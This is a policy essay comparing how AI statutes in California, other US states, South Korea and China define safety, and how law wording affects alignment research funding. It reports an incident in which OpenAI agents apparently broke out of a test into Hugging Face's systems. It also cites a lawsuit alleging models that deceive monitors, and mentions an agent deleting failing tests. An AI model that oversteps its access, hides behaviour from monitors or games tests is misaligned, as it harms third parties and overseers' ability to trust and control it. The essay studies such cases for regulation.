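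OpenAI therefore seems to have filed no report under SB 53. It disclosed the incident on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. Outsiders could not easily check whether it filed one, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of these reports.

#### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

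Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. It would have required developers to report any event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been harmed. The risk could increase through a critical failure of controls, for example, or through a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The agents' conduct fits both descriptions. But SB 1047 would have made a report only more likely, not certain, because the state would still have had to show that the risk had increased, which is also the main difficulty under SB 53.

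Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so. Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate such risks. In response to the criticism, Newsom's spokesperson said that the state had designed SB 53 "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers report any incident involving loss of control or deception, as well as events that were simply unexpected or that revealed a failure of safeguards. They argue that governments need incident reports to find out whether a risk has increased, so the duty to report should not depend on proof of the increase. This seems right for a duty that takes so little work. SB 53 requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

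OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This description fits the Hugging Face incident and sets no minimum number of deaths. By early October, Newsom had signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

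#### The Attorney General's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim requires 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Bonta also alleged that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive because it had developed models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

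Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the practices he calls risky. That could cost the company far more than a penalty for one unreported incident. If he wins, general laws that don't mention AI may do more to address loss of control in California than the statute that defines the term.

### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena found that both define the term exactly as SB 53 does. Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it. A company that operates in all three states has only one definition to learn, but the three laws also share a gap. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, without injuries or enormous damage, would raise the same doubts in each state.

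Colorado's legislature had addressed a different subject in May 2024, when it passed SB 205, which the law firm blog Inside Global Tech called a landmark AI anti-discrimination law. As passed, it required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. The biased hiring model is a central case under that law, but the law doesn't cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they made no such decisions.

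Colorado's and California's laws hardly overlap, although journalists and politicians often discuss both as AI safety laws. In August 2025, Colorado lawmakers postponed the start of their law from February to June 2026 to give themselves another session to revise it.

### Federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. Lawyers call this pre-emption. SB 53 includes a clause saying that the act does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it.

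President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that discouraged state regulation of AI and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, he criticised Colorado's law in particular, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) described the push for a uniform national policy as a threat to SB 53. Wiener called it absurd for the federal government to pass no rules itself while telling states not to pass any.

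The President cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the statutes stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Mission Local noted that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026.

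If Congress passes a law preempting state AI laws, its wording will determine which ones survive. Suppose it barred states from regulating "AI safety" without defining the term. California would have great difficulty arguing that a law about critical safety incidents was not about safety. Colorado could argue that its law was about discrimination, and could cite NIST's framework, which lists "safe" and "fair" as separate characteristics. That argument would not work against a ban on all state laws about AI.

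California's SB 53 shows what a narrower preemption clause might look like. It overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025, but only those specifically about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, for example, could still regulate biased hiring software.

The legislature also planned for federal standards that would replace only part of its own system. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then follow the federal standard instead, but it violates SB 53 if it fails to meet that standard. California could therefore enforce federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary.

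## South Korea's and China's AI statutes

The Korean and Chinese words for "safety", *anjeon* and *anquan*, share the characters 安全. Korean officials can distinguish safety from security because they have separate words for security, but Chinese officials use *anquan* for both. In January 2026, South Korea's general AI statute took effect, as did a single article on AI that China added to its Cybersecurity Law.

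### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Its purposes are to protect human rights and dignity, improve the quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

*AI 안전의 개념과 범위*, a paper by 유, 노 and 조 on the concept and scope of AI safety, called "AI safety" ambiguous as an object of policy because people confused it with trustworthiness, ethics, robustness and responsible AI. The three researchers asked whether AI safety was purely technical or also included companies' responsibilities and ethics. Two of them worked at South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

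What "safety" and "ethics" cover in South Korea's Act varies by provision. Article 27 provides for ethics principles, Article 32 puts safety duties on the developers of very large systems, and Article 12 gives the AI Safety Institute its legal basis. In the official English headings from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Articles 27 and 32 are both in the chapter "Ensuring AI ethics and trustworthiness".

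#### Ethics principles

Article 27 of South Korea's AI Basic Act lets the government set principles of AI ethics. ECIPE, a trade-policy think tank in Brussels, says they cover human life and health, access to products, and AI's contribution to human life and prosperity. It contrasts them with Europe's codes of ethics, which it thinks are turning into "semi-binding law".

The government issued its principles on 21 August 2026, in 관계부처 합동's *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), a joint document of several ministries. The preface sorts the problems that AI raises into three levels:

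- For individuals, people may rely too much on AI and lose some of their autonomy.
- For society, the ministries mention fair payment for data and creative works used in training, changes to jobs, and false information that threatens democratic decisions.
- For humanity, they mention the burden on resources and the environment, and the effects on future generations.

This list omits loss of control, even at the level of humanity. The worry about autonomy is that people will stop thinking for themselves, which could happen even with a system that follows instructions perfectly. "Ethics" here is therefore close to meaning harms from systems in use, although the principles also apply to development. They set out shared values for everyone involved in AI, so a company would not break the law just by ignoring them.

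#### The institute's definition of safety

The Act defines "AI safety" only in Article 12, according to slides by Korea AISI (2025) that quote the article. It means a state in which people's "life, body, property and so on" are protected from risks that may arise in connection with AI, and the basis for trust in an AI society remains intact.

The first half of the Korean definition resembles NIST's definition of "safe", which also concerns life, health and property. The second half makes it wider by including damage to public trust in AI, which a bank's biased credit model could cause without endangering anyone's life. The definition also includes loss of control, because it covers any risk connected with AI, however capable the system is.

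The institute evidently takes the inclusive reading of "safety". The same slides list unreliability, bias and loss of control together as risks from malfunctions, with separate headings for malicious use and for wider effects on society, such as those on jobs, privacy and the environment. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* used the same three headings. The slides also distinguish AI safety (*anjeon*) from AI security (*boan*) and national security (*anbo*). The South Korean institute has kept "safety" in its name, while the American and British ones have dropped it.

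Article 12 lists six tasks for the institute: analysing risks, studying policy, researching evaluation methods, researching technology and standards, cooperating with other countries, and helping to make systems safe under Article 32. The Act gives the institute a firmer basis than its American counterpart has, but it doesn't guarantee that the institute will continue, because the science minister "may" operate it but is not required to.

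### The safety duty for the largest systems

Article 32 of South Korea's statute is the provision most like the frontier AI laws in Europe and California. It requires a company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life cycle, and to set up a risk-management system that monitors and responds to AI-related safety accidents. The company must submit the results to the science minister. NYCU, a Taiwanese university, compares the article's scope with that of California's vetoed SB 1047, though the Korean article lacks that bill's detailed list of critical harms.

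A system has to meet three conditions, as the software industry association BSA (2026) explains in comments to the ministry:

1. Its developers used at least 10^26 floating-point operations in total to train it.
2. It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
3. It risks having a broad and serious effect on human life, bodily safety and fundamental rights.

The threshold is in the enforcement decree, which the government can change more easily than the Act. The Ministry of Science and ICT said in a press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that it had considered foreign rules and the progress of the technology. The unofficial English version mistakenly describes the threshold as operations "per second", when it is the total number of operations used in training.

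Article 32 applies only to very capable systems, but the third condition refers to fundamental rights, so the risks the article covers include some discrimination. It therefore fits the advanced-AI reading less closely than California's law does.

#### Whether loss of control falls within it

Neither the three conditions nor the definitions that BSA reports from a draft ministry notice on Article 32 mention loss of control. The notice, still a draft in late August 2026, would define "risk" as the likelihood and severity of harm to life, bodily safety or fundamental rights at any point in the life cycle.

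Like the EU's definition of systemic risk, the draft identifies risks by what they endanger without specifying their causes, so it doesn't exclude loss of control. Its reference to the whole life cycle also supports this reading, because the life cycle includes testing before release.

The South Korean science ministry's guidelines of January 2026 deal with "reasonably foreseeable risks", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*. A company might argue that nobody could foresee its system escaping. This would be hard to maintain in South Korea, because *AI 위험 유형 및 사례 분석*, by 노, 유 and colleagues at a Korean software-policy institute, had already named uncontrollability among the likely risks of more powerful frontier models.

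The company could also base an argument on the draft's definition of a safety accident, which requires a risk to materialise, or serious harm to public safety to occur, because of a "failure or the like" of the AI. An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal has not failed in the way a crashed server has. But "or the like" leaves room for other causes, and the AI Safety Institute classes loss of control as a malfunction.

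On balance, Article 32 covers loss of control, at least where it could seriously harm people. A company must look for this risk and reduce it. Whether it must also report an incident depends on the final wording of the ministry's notice.

#### What counts as a reportable accident

The draft would require a company to report a safety accident within 24 hours of learning of it. The company would then have seven days from that report to describe its first response, and 15 days from the same report to submit a final report on the outcome. The final report would cover the cause, the damage, any remaining risk and plans to prevent a repeat.

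If an agent above the threshold broke out of a test and into a Korean company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, a regulator could argue that the intrusion was an accident even if nobody was hurt. This is because the Korean draft, unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, has no minimum number of deaths, and BSA points out that South Korea's constitution protects privacy and property as fundamental rights. If the agent had only deceived its evaluators, the developer would probably have nothing to report, though it should still treat the deception as a risk.

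BSA objects that the definitions are too vague, because the constitution also protects equality, free expression and the choice of occupation. It says companies might therefore report minor errors, or look for fewer risks so they have less to report. It wants the ministry to define "risk" and "safety accident" by concrete, severe harms, such as death, serious injury or major property damage.

This request is reasonable for accidents, because a company with 24 hours to act needs to know what to look for. It is much less reasonable for risks, because if "risk" meant only death, injury and property damage, a developer could leave discrimination out of its assessment. The ministry could avoid this by setting a minimum severity only for reports.

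BSA also asked the ministry to wait for a working group, launched in March 2026, that is considering changes to the Act. BSA expects the group to discuss whether computing power is still the right measure, and whether the duties should apply to models or to the systems companies build from them. Under the draft, a company whose substantial modifications bring a model within Article 32 would take on all the duties, even if it knows little about the original training.

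### High-impact AI

The rules on high-impact AI depend on what a system does, not on how much computing power went into it. The Act defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in listed fields. In CSET's translation, the fields include energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, student assessment, and decisions about jobs and loans.

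The drafters clearly had systems like the biased hiring model in mind. In its press release, the ministry explained what an impact assessment contains using the example of a company that violates job applicants' right to equality by discriminating on gender. The guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, also uses recruitment as its worked example.

| Question | Article 32 | High-impact rules |
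|---|---|---|
| What brings a system in? | Computing power, advanced technology and serious risk | A listed use and a potentially significant effect |
| What must the company do? | Manage risks over the life cycle and respond to accidents | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records |
| Is the biased hiring model covered? | Only if it meets all three conditions | Yes |
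| Is the agent that deletes failing tests covered? | Only if it meets all three conditions | Probably not, because software repair is not a listed use |

The guideline describes the operators' duties as measures to secure "safety and trustworthiness", using the same word for safety, *anjeonseong*, as the title of Article 32. The word in the Act therefore covers both extreme risks from the most capable systems and accidents with today's products.

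Both sets of duties are binding, but enforcement has been light so far. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. The Act also exempts AI used solely for national defence or security.

### South Korean institutions and research money

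The Act confirmed the role of the AI Safety Institute, which was already operating in 2025. Four days after the Act took effect, the institute hosted a workshop with American officials and scientists on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. About 30 of its researchers attended, according to the institute's own account (인공지능안전연구소, 2026). They discussed how language models and agents might change these threats, which is work on misuse rather than alignment.

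The Act's effect on research funding is harder to see. The government's AI plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회·과학기술정보통신부, 2026), has twelve strategic areas, including computing infrastructure, talent, AI models, defence and culture, but none has safety in its title. *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (김, 2026), an overview of government AI programmes, lists "ethics, safety and trust" together as part of a wider national goal. That grouping does not show how much money goes to any of the three, let alone to alignment.

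The 2026 version of the Act also has new articles on AI research institutes in its chapter on technology and industry, but their headings don't mention safety. The ministry planned to help companies pay for verification, certification and impact assessments. That money would mostly support checks on products, including hiring systems, rather than research on controlling more advanced AI.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

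Translators have translated the Chinese word *anquan* as both "security" and "safety" in the official English names of Chinese documents. It is "security" in the Cybersecurity Law, literally a law on "network *anquan*", and "safety" in the AI Safety Governance Framework. The word can cover a stolen password, a factory accident or a threat to the state.

A Chinese drafter must therefore add words to make the engineers' distinction between unintended harm and deliberate attack. Readers of an English translation may see a choice between "safety" and "security" that the drafter never made.

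#### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

China has no general AI statute. The *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, included in AGORA, is a proposal by academics that legislators have not enacted. They instead amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an article on AI that took effect on 1 January 2026.

The article's first sentence commits the state to supporting research on AI theory and algorithms and to building up training data and computing power. It also commits the state to improving ethics norms, strengthening risk monitoring and assessment, strengthening *anquan* supervision, and promoting the use and healthy development of AI. The article defines neither "ethics" nor *anquan*.

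The article's wording suggests that *anquan* supervision covers more than protecting AI systems and networks from attack, although the statute's subject, cybersecurity, could support that narrower reading. The sentence on supervision uses *anquan* alone, while the next sentence, which encourages the use of AI to improve cybersecurity, uses the full phrase "network *anquan*". Ethics norms and risk assessment also go beyond protection from hackers.

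The broader reading is better, and it can include both discrimination and loss of control. The article is binding law, but it mainly sets out what the state should promote. It doesn't require companies to carry out any specific test, so officials have to set out the details in other documents.

#### The governance framework

A national standards committee on cybersecurity published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, before legislators adopted the amendment. The framework uses *anquan* in the inclusive sense, covering bias and discrimination, data leaks, cyberattacks and harmful content, as well as dangers from much more capable systems.

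One of the framework's principles is to prevent loss of control. The framework does not rule out that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. This is much closer to the usual argument about aligning advanced AI than anything in the Cybersecurity Law. That argument does not require self-awareness, however, since a system can pursue the wrong goal without it.

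The framework is guidance, so a company does not break the law just by departing from it. It could still matter a good deal if regulators or standards committees make its recommendations binding.

#### Ethics review of research

China's ethics review rules regulate research more directly. The science ministry and nine other bodies issued trial measures that took effect in December 2023. Universities, research institutes and companies that work in ethically sensitive fields must set up a committee to review projects. For AI, reviewers consider whether algorithms and systems are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable.

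Some projects need a second review by outside experts. These include highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health, and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. A team building an AI system to run an intensive-care ward without a doctor approving its decisions would probably need both reviews. Research on how coding agents cheat on tests is closer to alignment, but it might need neither.

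"Ethics" in these measures therefore includes a form of control, whereas South Korea's ministries left loss of control out of the preface to their principles. The Chinese measures are binding on the institutions they cover, but they govern whether projects may go ahead, not whether they receive funding. They resemble the compulsory ethics statements that the US Congress removed from its AI bill in 2020. In August 2025 China's industry ministry also published ethics rules specifically for AI, but these were a draft and not binding.

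The AI article provides for research support but sets no amount and reserves no share for safety. There is no clear evidence that it has changed how much China spends on alignment or on bias. It also did not create a safety institute. Chinese research organisations had already launched a network for such work, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025.

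## Whether laws should use one broad word or separate terms

Chinese officials use a single word, *anquan*, for almost every kind of AI risk, while California's legislators defined catastrophic risk partly by the number of people killed or injured. Researchers disagree about which approach is better. Most of them write about how to define a research field rather than how to draft a statute, but a field's definition affects which projects funders consider and which experts legislators consult.

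### One word for every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a very broad definition of AI safety, which they call the Safety Conception. A research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. They compare this with two narrower definitions. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophic risks from future systems, and the Engineering Conception limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as estimating how likely each hazard is.

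They think a good definition should explain why the research that people already call AI safety belongs together. The Catastrophic Conception does this badly, because most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models. The causes of small and large harms also overlap. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because its training text contained such material. The Engineering Conception leaves out philosophical work on why a capable agent might seek power, although that work is central to the field.

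A good definition should also help to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community organised around each definition. Under the Safety Conception, funders rank every project by how much harm they expect it to prevent. Under the other two definitions, some projects lose out before anyone has compared them. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders should accept projects that never mention catastrophe.

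Their definition still leaves out research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, and on justice for people whom a system has already harmed, because neither mainly aims to prevent harm. A statute on "safe and ethical" AI could cover both subjects under "ethical", so that word isn't redundant even if "safe" is very broad.

One worry is that work on catastrophic risks would lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect it would not.

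This answer assumes that funders can rank projects correctly, as those in the imagined community can by stipulation. A real programme officer might have to compare an audit of hiring software, which could produce results within a year, with a method for supervising systems that don't exist yet. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that work on existing systems is much easier to assess. They use this point against the Catastrophic Conception, but it also suggests that if one broad word covers both projects, the one that is easier to assess will tend to get funded, whatever its merits.

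#### What a review of the literature supports

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also want a broad definition of safety. They argue that tying safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who approach the subject differently and mislead the public about what the field does. They add that it may lead people who doubt predictions of existential risk to resist safety measures in general.

To find out what the field studies, they searched two research databases, which returned 2,666 papers, and found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. These include noisy data, undesirable behaviour, adversarial attacks, inadequate monitoring and unsafe exploration, in which an agent does damage while learning by trial and error.

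The review is fairly conclusive evidence that published research on AI safety is not mainly about existential risk, but weaker evidence of how much of that research concerns alignment. The reviewers searched for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", which was likely to return many papers on robustness to noisy data, although they excluded papers that did not give a clear need for safe AI as a motive. They also spread alignment over several types of risk. They put corrigibility under undesirable behaviour, the smallest group, but put agents whose goals depart from human preferences under "lack of control enforcement" and some wrongly specified rewards under unsafe exploration.

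If most research called "safety" is about reliability, an agency that invites proposals on "safety" and picks the best will probably fund mostly reliability research. The review supports a broad definition of the field, but it also gives alignment researchers a reason to want statutes to name alignment as well as "safety".

### Alignment as a system requirement

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that alignment is not part of safety. In systems engineering, a requirement states what a system should do to satisfy the people it serves, and safety means preventing the system from harming people, the environment or assets. Khlaaf classes alignment as a requirement because it concerns whether a system meets human goals and values. She thinks developers who confuse the two can claim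 a system is safe merely because it does what they intended.

She illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. One requirement is that the car move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it from crossing a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could always reach the correct lane and still cause collisions while changing lanes.

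The distinction matters most when the developer's intention is harmful. Suppose a lender develops a model to recover as much money as possible from people in debt, and is willing to let it threaten them at night. The model does what the lender intends, so it is aligned in the sense that many alignment researchers use, but it harms the borrowers. A law that funded only alignment would do little to protect them.

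However, loss of control still counts as "safety" under Khlaaf's argument, because her definition also covers failures that happen while a system pursues its intended purpose. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, they harmed another company, whether or not anyone calls their goals misaligned. An official could still reject a grant proposal by quoting her statement that alignment should not "be considered a subset of safety". The applicant could avoid this by describing the harm the project would prevent instead of the values it would give the system.

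Khlaaf's view is that bias can also be a safety problem. One of her sample hazards is a language model whose output disproportionately harms some groups, and she rates its severity as critical. NIST also borrowed its definition of "safe" from engineering, but it put bias under fairness. A legislature that adopts "the engineering meaning" of safety would therefore still have to specify which one it means.

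Khlaaf proposes that developers assess risk within an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. This approach suits a hiring model, which has one task and a known group of applicants. It is much harder to apply to general-purpose models, which have so many possible uses that Khlaaf calls evaluating their safety intractable unless someone sets such limits. A law on advanced AI could still use the idea. If a developer had to state the conditions its agent should stay within, a regulator could treat any departure as a reportable event without having to prove what the agent's goals were.

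### The case for naming advanced risks

The case for separate terms has two premises. First, officials tend to fund what they already know how to judge, so a subject that a law doesn't name may get no funding. Second, a company needs to know what triggers a duty before it can comply, as California's legislators recognised when they put numerical thresholds in SB 53.

Lin and colleagues come close to this position. They argue that precise terms help public agencies and foundations direct money to particular risks, and help policymakers write rules that fit those risks. But they separate accidents from attacks, which leaves bias and misalignment together under "safety". Protecting money for alignment requires a further distinction, which the same reasoning would support.

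Some evidence for the first premise comes from outside the countries whose laws have received the most attention. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied how African governments discuss AI. They separated "proximate" risks, such as disinformation and bias from existing systems, from "structural" risks, which include the concentration of power and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements by ten governments and the African Union, along with AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the Union.

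When these governments discussed safety, they overwhelmingly meant proximate risks. Morocco put the most emphasis on the risks of advanced AI. The sample is small, and Iluobe and Selvan left out some material because of language and translation problems. They also studied only what governments said, without examining what they spent. A government with few specialists may have good reason to begin with disinformation that is already affecting its elections. Even so, the pattern fits the claim that officials who decide for themselves what "safety" means will usually choose familiar problems.

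#### The costs of separate terms

Giving a subject its own name makes it easier to protect but also easier to remove. The British government removed bias from its AI institute's work with a single announcement. A minister who had promised only "safety" could have neglected bias just as thoroughly, but would have found it harder to say that the institute's work no longer covered it.

A list of named risks also goes out of date. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* that some federal provisions on AI took more than a year to pass, including one that took 664 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5. A broad word can cover a risk that nobody had noticed when the legislature voted, without the amendment that a closed list would need.

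Harding and Kirk-Giannini see a problem with funding only work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Researchers who experiment on today's models would have to argue that their results will hold for later ones. Two teams could run nearly the same experiments, and only the team that made this argument would qualify. The funder would be selecting people for their beliefs about the future as well as for the quality of their work.

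A drafter can avoid most of this problem by naming the fault in the system rather than when the harm might occur or how large it might be. "Research on systems that pursue unintended goals or conceal their behaviour from the people supervising them" would cover research on the agent that deleted failing tests, as well as on much more capable systems. Applicants would not need to predict when advanced AI will arrive. The wording would still exclude most research on hiring bias, so a legislature that also wanted to cover that research would have to name it separately.

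### Which risks US federal documents mention

If legislators mostly address familiar risks, this should be visible in their laws and bills. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) tested a way to check this by having a language model classify more than 950 documents from AGORA, the online collection of AI laws and policies, by the risks they cover. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET, the Georgetown centre that took part. By April 2026 the project had classified more than 1,000 documents.

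The model scored each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 risks. A 1 meant the document did not mention the risk, and a 2 meant it mentioned the risk briefly, in no more than a few sentences. A 3 meant it described specific measures against the risk, usually in at least a paragraph.

Hung and colleagues then used the scores for 684 US federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table gives their counts for the risks most relevant to the meaning of "safety" and for the least covered risks.

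| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals or values | 38 | 6% | 10 |
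| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 1 |
| Devaluation of human work and creativity | 16 | 2% | 0 |
| Interactions between several AI agents | 9 | 1% | 1 |
| Welfare and rights of AI systems | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Misaligned goals appear in fewer than half as many documents as discrimination does, and far fewer documents describe what to do about them. But federal documents mention dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop weapons, more often than discrimination, so they do not simply neglect advanced AI in favour of bias. They mention both topics much less often than security and robustness, which concern ordinary products as well as the most capable models.

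Hung and colleagues observe that risks that fit established regulatory categories, such as privacy and security, tend to get more attention and detail. This supports the argument that officials favour what they know. Risks from multiple agents acting together have no such category, although a panel of 272 experts judged several economic sectors highly vulnerable to them.

By these counts, no risk received detailed measures in even half of the documents that mentioned it. Hung and colleagues warn that if a document names a risk without giving assessment criteria or a means of enforcement, companies may be unsure what counts as compliance. They also warn that too much detail may commit everyone to the wrong remedy. A separate term for loss of control would therefore achieve little unless the law also specified what a developer had to do about it.

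#### How reliable the counts are

Six documents are a very small sample for choosing a model to classify hundreds. Hung and colleagues give no error rate for the classifications and list more extensive validation as future work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project with CSET, found that the model tended to report coverage that was not there. The true numbers may therefore be lower, but it is unclear from this finding whether the model overcounts discrimination and misaligned goals equally.

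The result for "governance failure", meaning rules and oversight that cannot keep up with AI, is clearly unsafe to use. This risk was among the most covered in the pilot and appears in 267 of the federal documents, but the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warns that the model did not interpret the category well enough for its high ranking to be reliable. The appendix by Hung and colleagues also swaps the description of fraud with that of cyberattacks and weapons, so the figures for those two risks may be unreliable.

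The bottom of the ranking looks more reliable. The welfare of AI systems, interactions between agents and the devaluation of human work were the least covered risks in both the pilot and the federal study. A model that over-reports coverage would be unlikely to miss these subjects in many documents. But the two studies used the same model and overlapping documents, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

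#### Why the counts say little about money

The study's scoring rules limit its use in the dispute over "safety", because a document counts as covering a risk only if it addresses that risk specifically. A law that funds research on "safe AI" without further explanation would probably not count as covering misaligned goals, even though an agency could lawfully spend all the money on studying them. The study therefore measures how often federal documents name alignment, but not how often they permit research on it.

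The federal study also counts every document equally, whether proposed or enacted, so a bill that never reached a vote has the same weight as a major executive order. AGORA divides large acts into sections, so a long defence act can appear in the count many times and a short statute only once. The Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET group that runs AGORA, lists 37 sections on AI for the 2026 defence act. Counting defence acts repeatedly may partly explain why 415 of the 684 documents mention national security.

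AGORA also omits most general laws, because it collects documents that deal directly with AI. Federal law already forbids much discrimination in employment and lending, whether or not a company uses a model. The figure of 87 documents therefore understates the legal protection against biased AI. Fewer general laws cover loss of control, though those on negligence or computer crime might apply to some of its results.

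None of these figures measures spending. The NSF's programme on safe systems depended on a solicitation that described misalignment in a few words, and the British alignment fund is not based on any statute, so a ranking by number of documents would miss the importance of both. To connect legal wording with funding, a researcher would have to trace particular laws through appropriations and solicitations to individual awards, and compare subjects that Congress named with similar ones it left out.

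### Agreeing on policies but not on reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that people concerned with near-term harms and people concerned with long-term risks could work together through an incompletely theorized agreement, an idea borrowed from constitutional law. The two camps can support a policy without agreeing on why it is good, just as judges with different theories of the constitution can agree that a claimant should win.

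People who audit hiring software and people who research alignment could both support funding for interpretability research without agreeing on which risk is more serious. An auditor wants to know whether a model relies on features that reveal an applicant's sex, while an alignment researcher wants to know whether a model is deceiving the people who test it. Observing the model's behaviour may not be enough to answer either question, so both have reason to want better ways of looking inside it.

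Legislators can agree on an undefined word in a statute without agreeing on a policy. Suppose ten legislators support a bill that provides $100 million for "safe AI". Six expect it to fund research on bias, and four expect research on alignment. The bill passes because nobody asks for a definition. The agency then spends all the money on bias and reliability, and the four have no legal remedy because courts leave the division of such a sum to the agency.

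Stix and Maas anticipated this problem, warning that the two camps could end up with the worst of both worlds if they settle only on vague principles. Their proposal therefore better supports a bill that divides the money, with $60 million for bias and $40 million for alignment, and gives little support for leaving "safety" undefined. The ten legislators could all vote for the divided bill too, and each group would know what it had obtained.

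A practical argument for vague wording is that, if a precise bill would fail, a vague one still gives agencies authority and perhaps money, which sympathetic officials can use later. The NSF's programme on safe systems began roughly this way. But alignment researchers had no guarantee that NSF staff would be interested, and no claim on the money when the programme ended. The argument is much weaker for laws that impose duties on companies, because companies can contest a vague word in court.

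Even a specific agreement may not last. Stix and Maas describe theirs as a stopgap and accept that it could be brittle. If the budget for interpretability fell by half, the two camps would want to keep different projects, and a law that did not state its reasons would not help an official choose between them. Judges would also have less guidance in interpreting it, particularly in the European Union, where they read a provision in light of its purpose.

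Legislators can reduce this risk by reserving a minimum amount for each subject and letting the agency decide how to spend the rest. In the example, the bill could guarantee $30 million each for bias and alignment, and let officials spend the remaining $40 million on any research into harms from AI. The broad word would let the agency fund research into risks that nobody had predicted, and the minimums would prevent it from dropping either subject. If one field had few good proposals in a given year, the agency might have to fund some weaker projects, unless the law allowed it to carry the money over.
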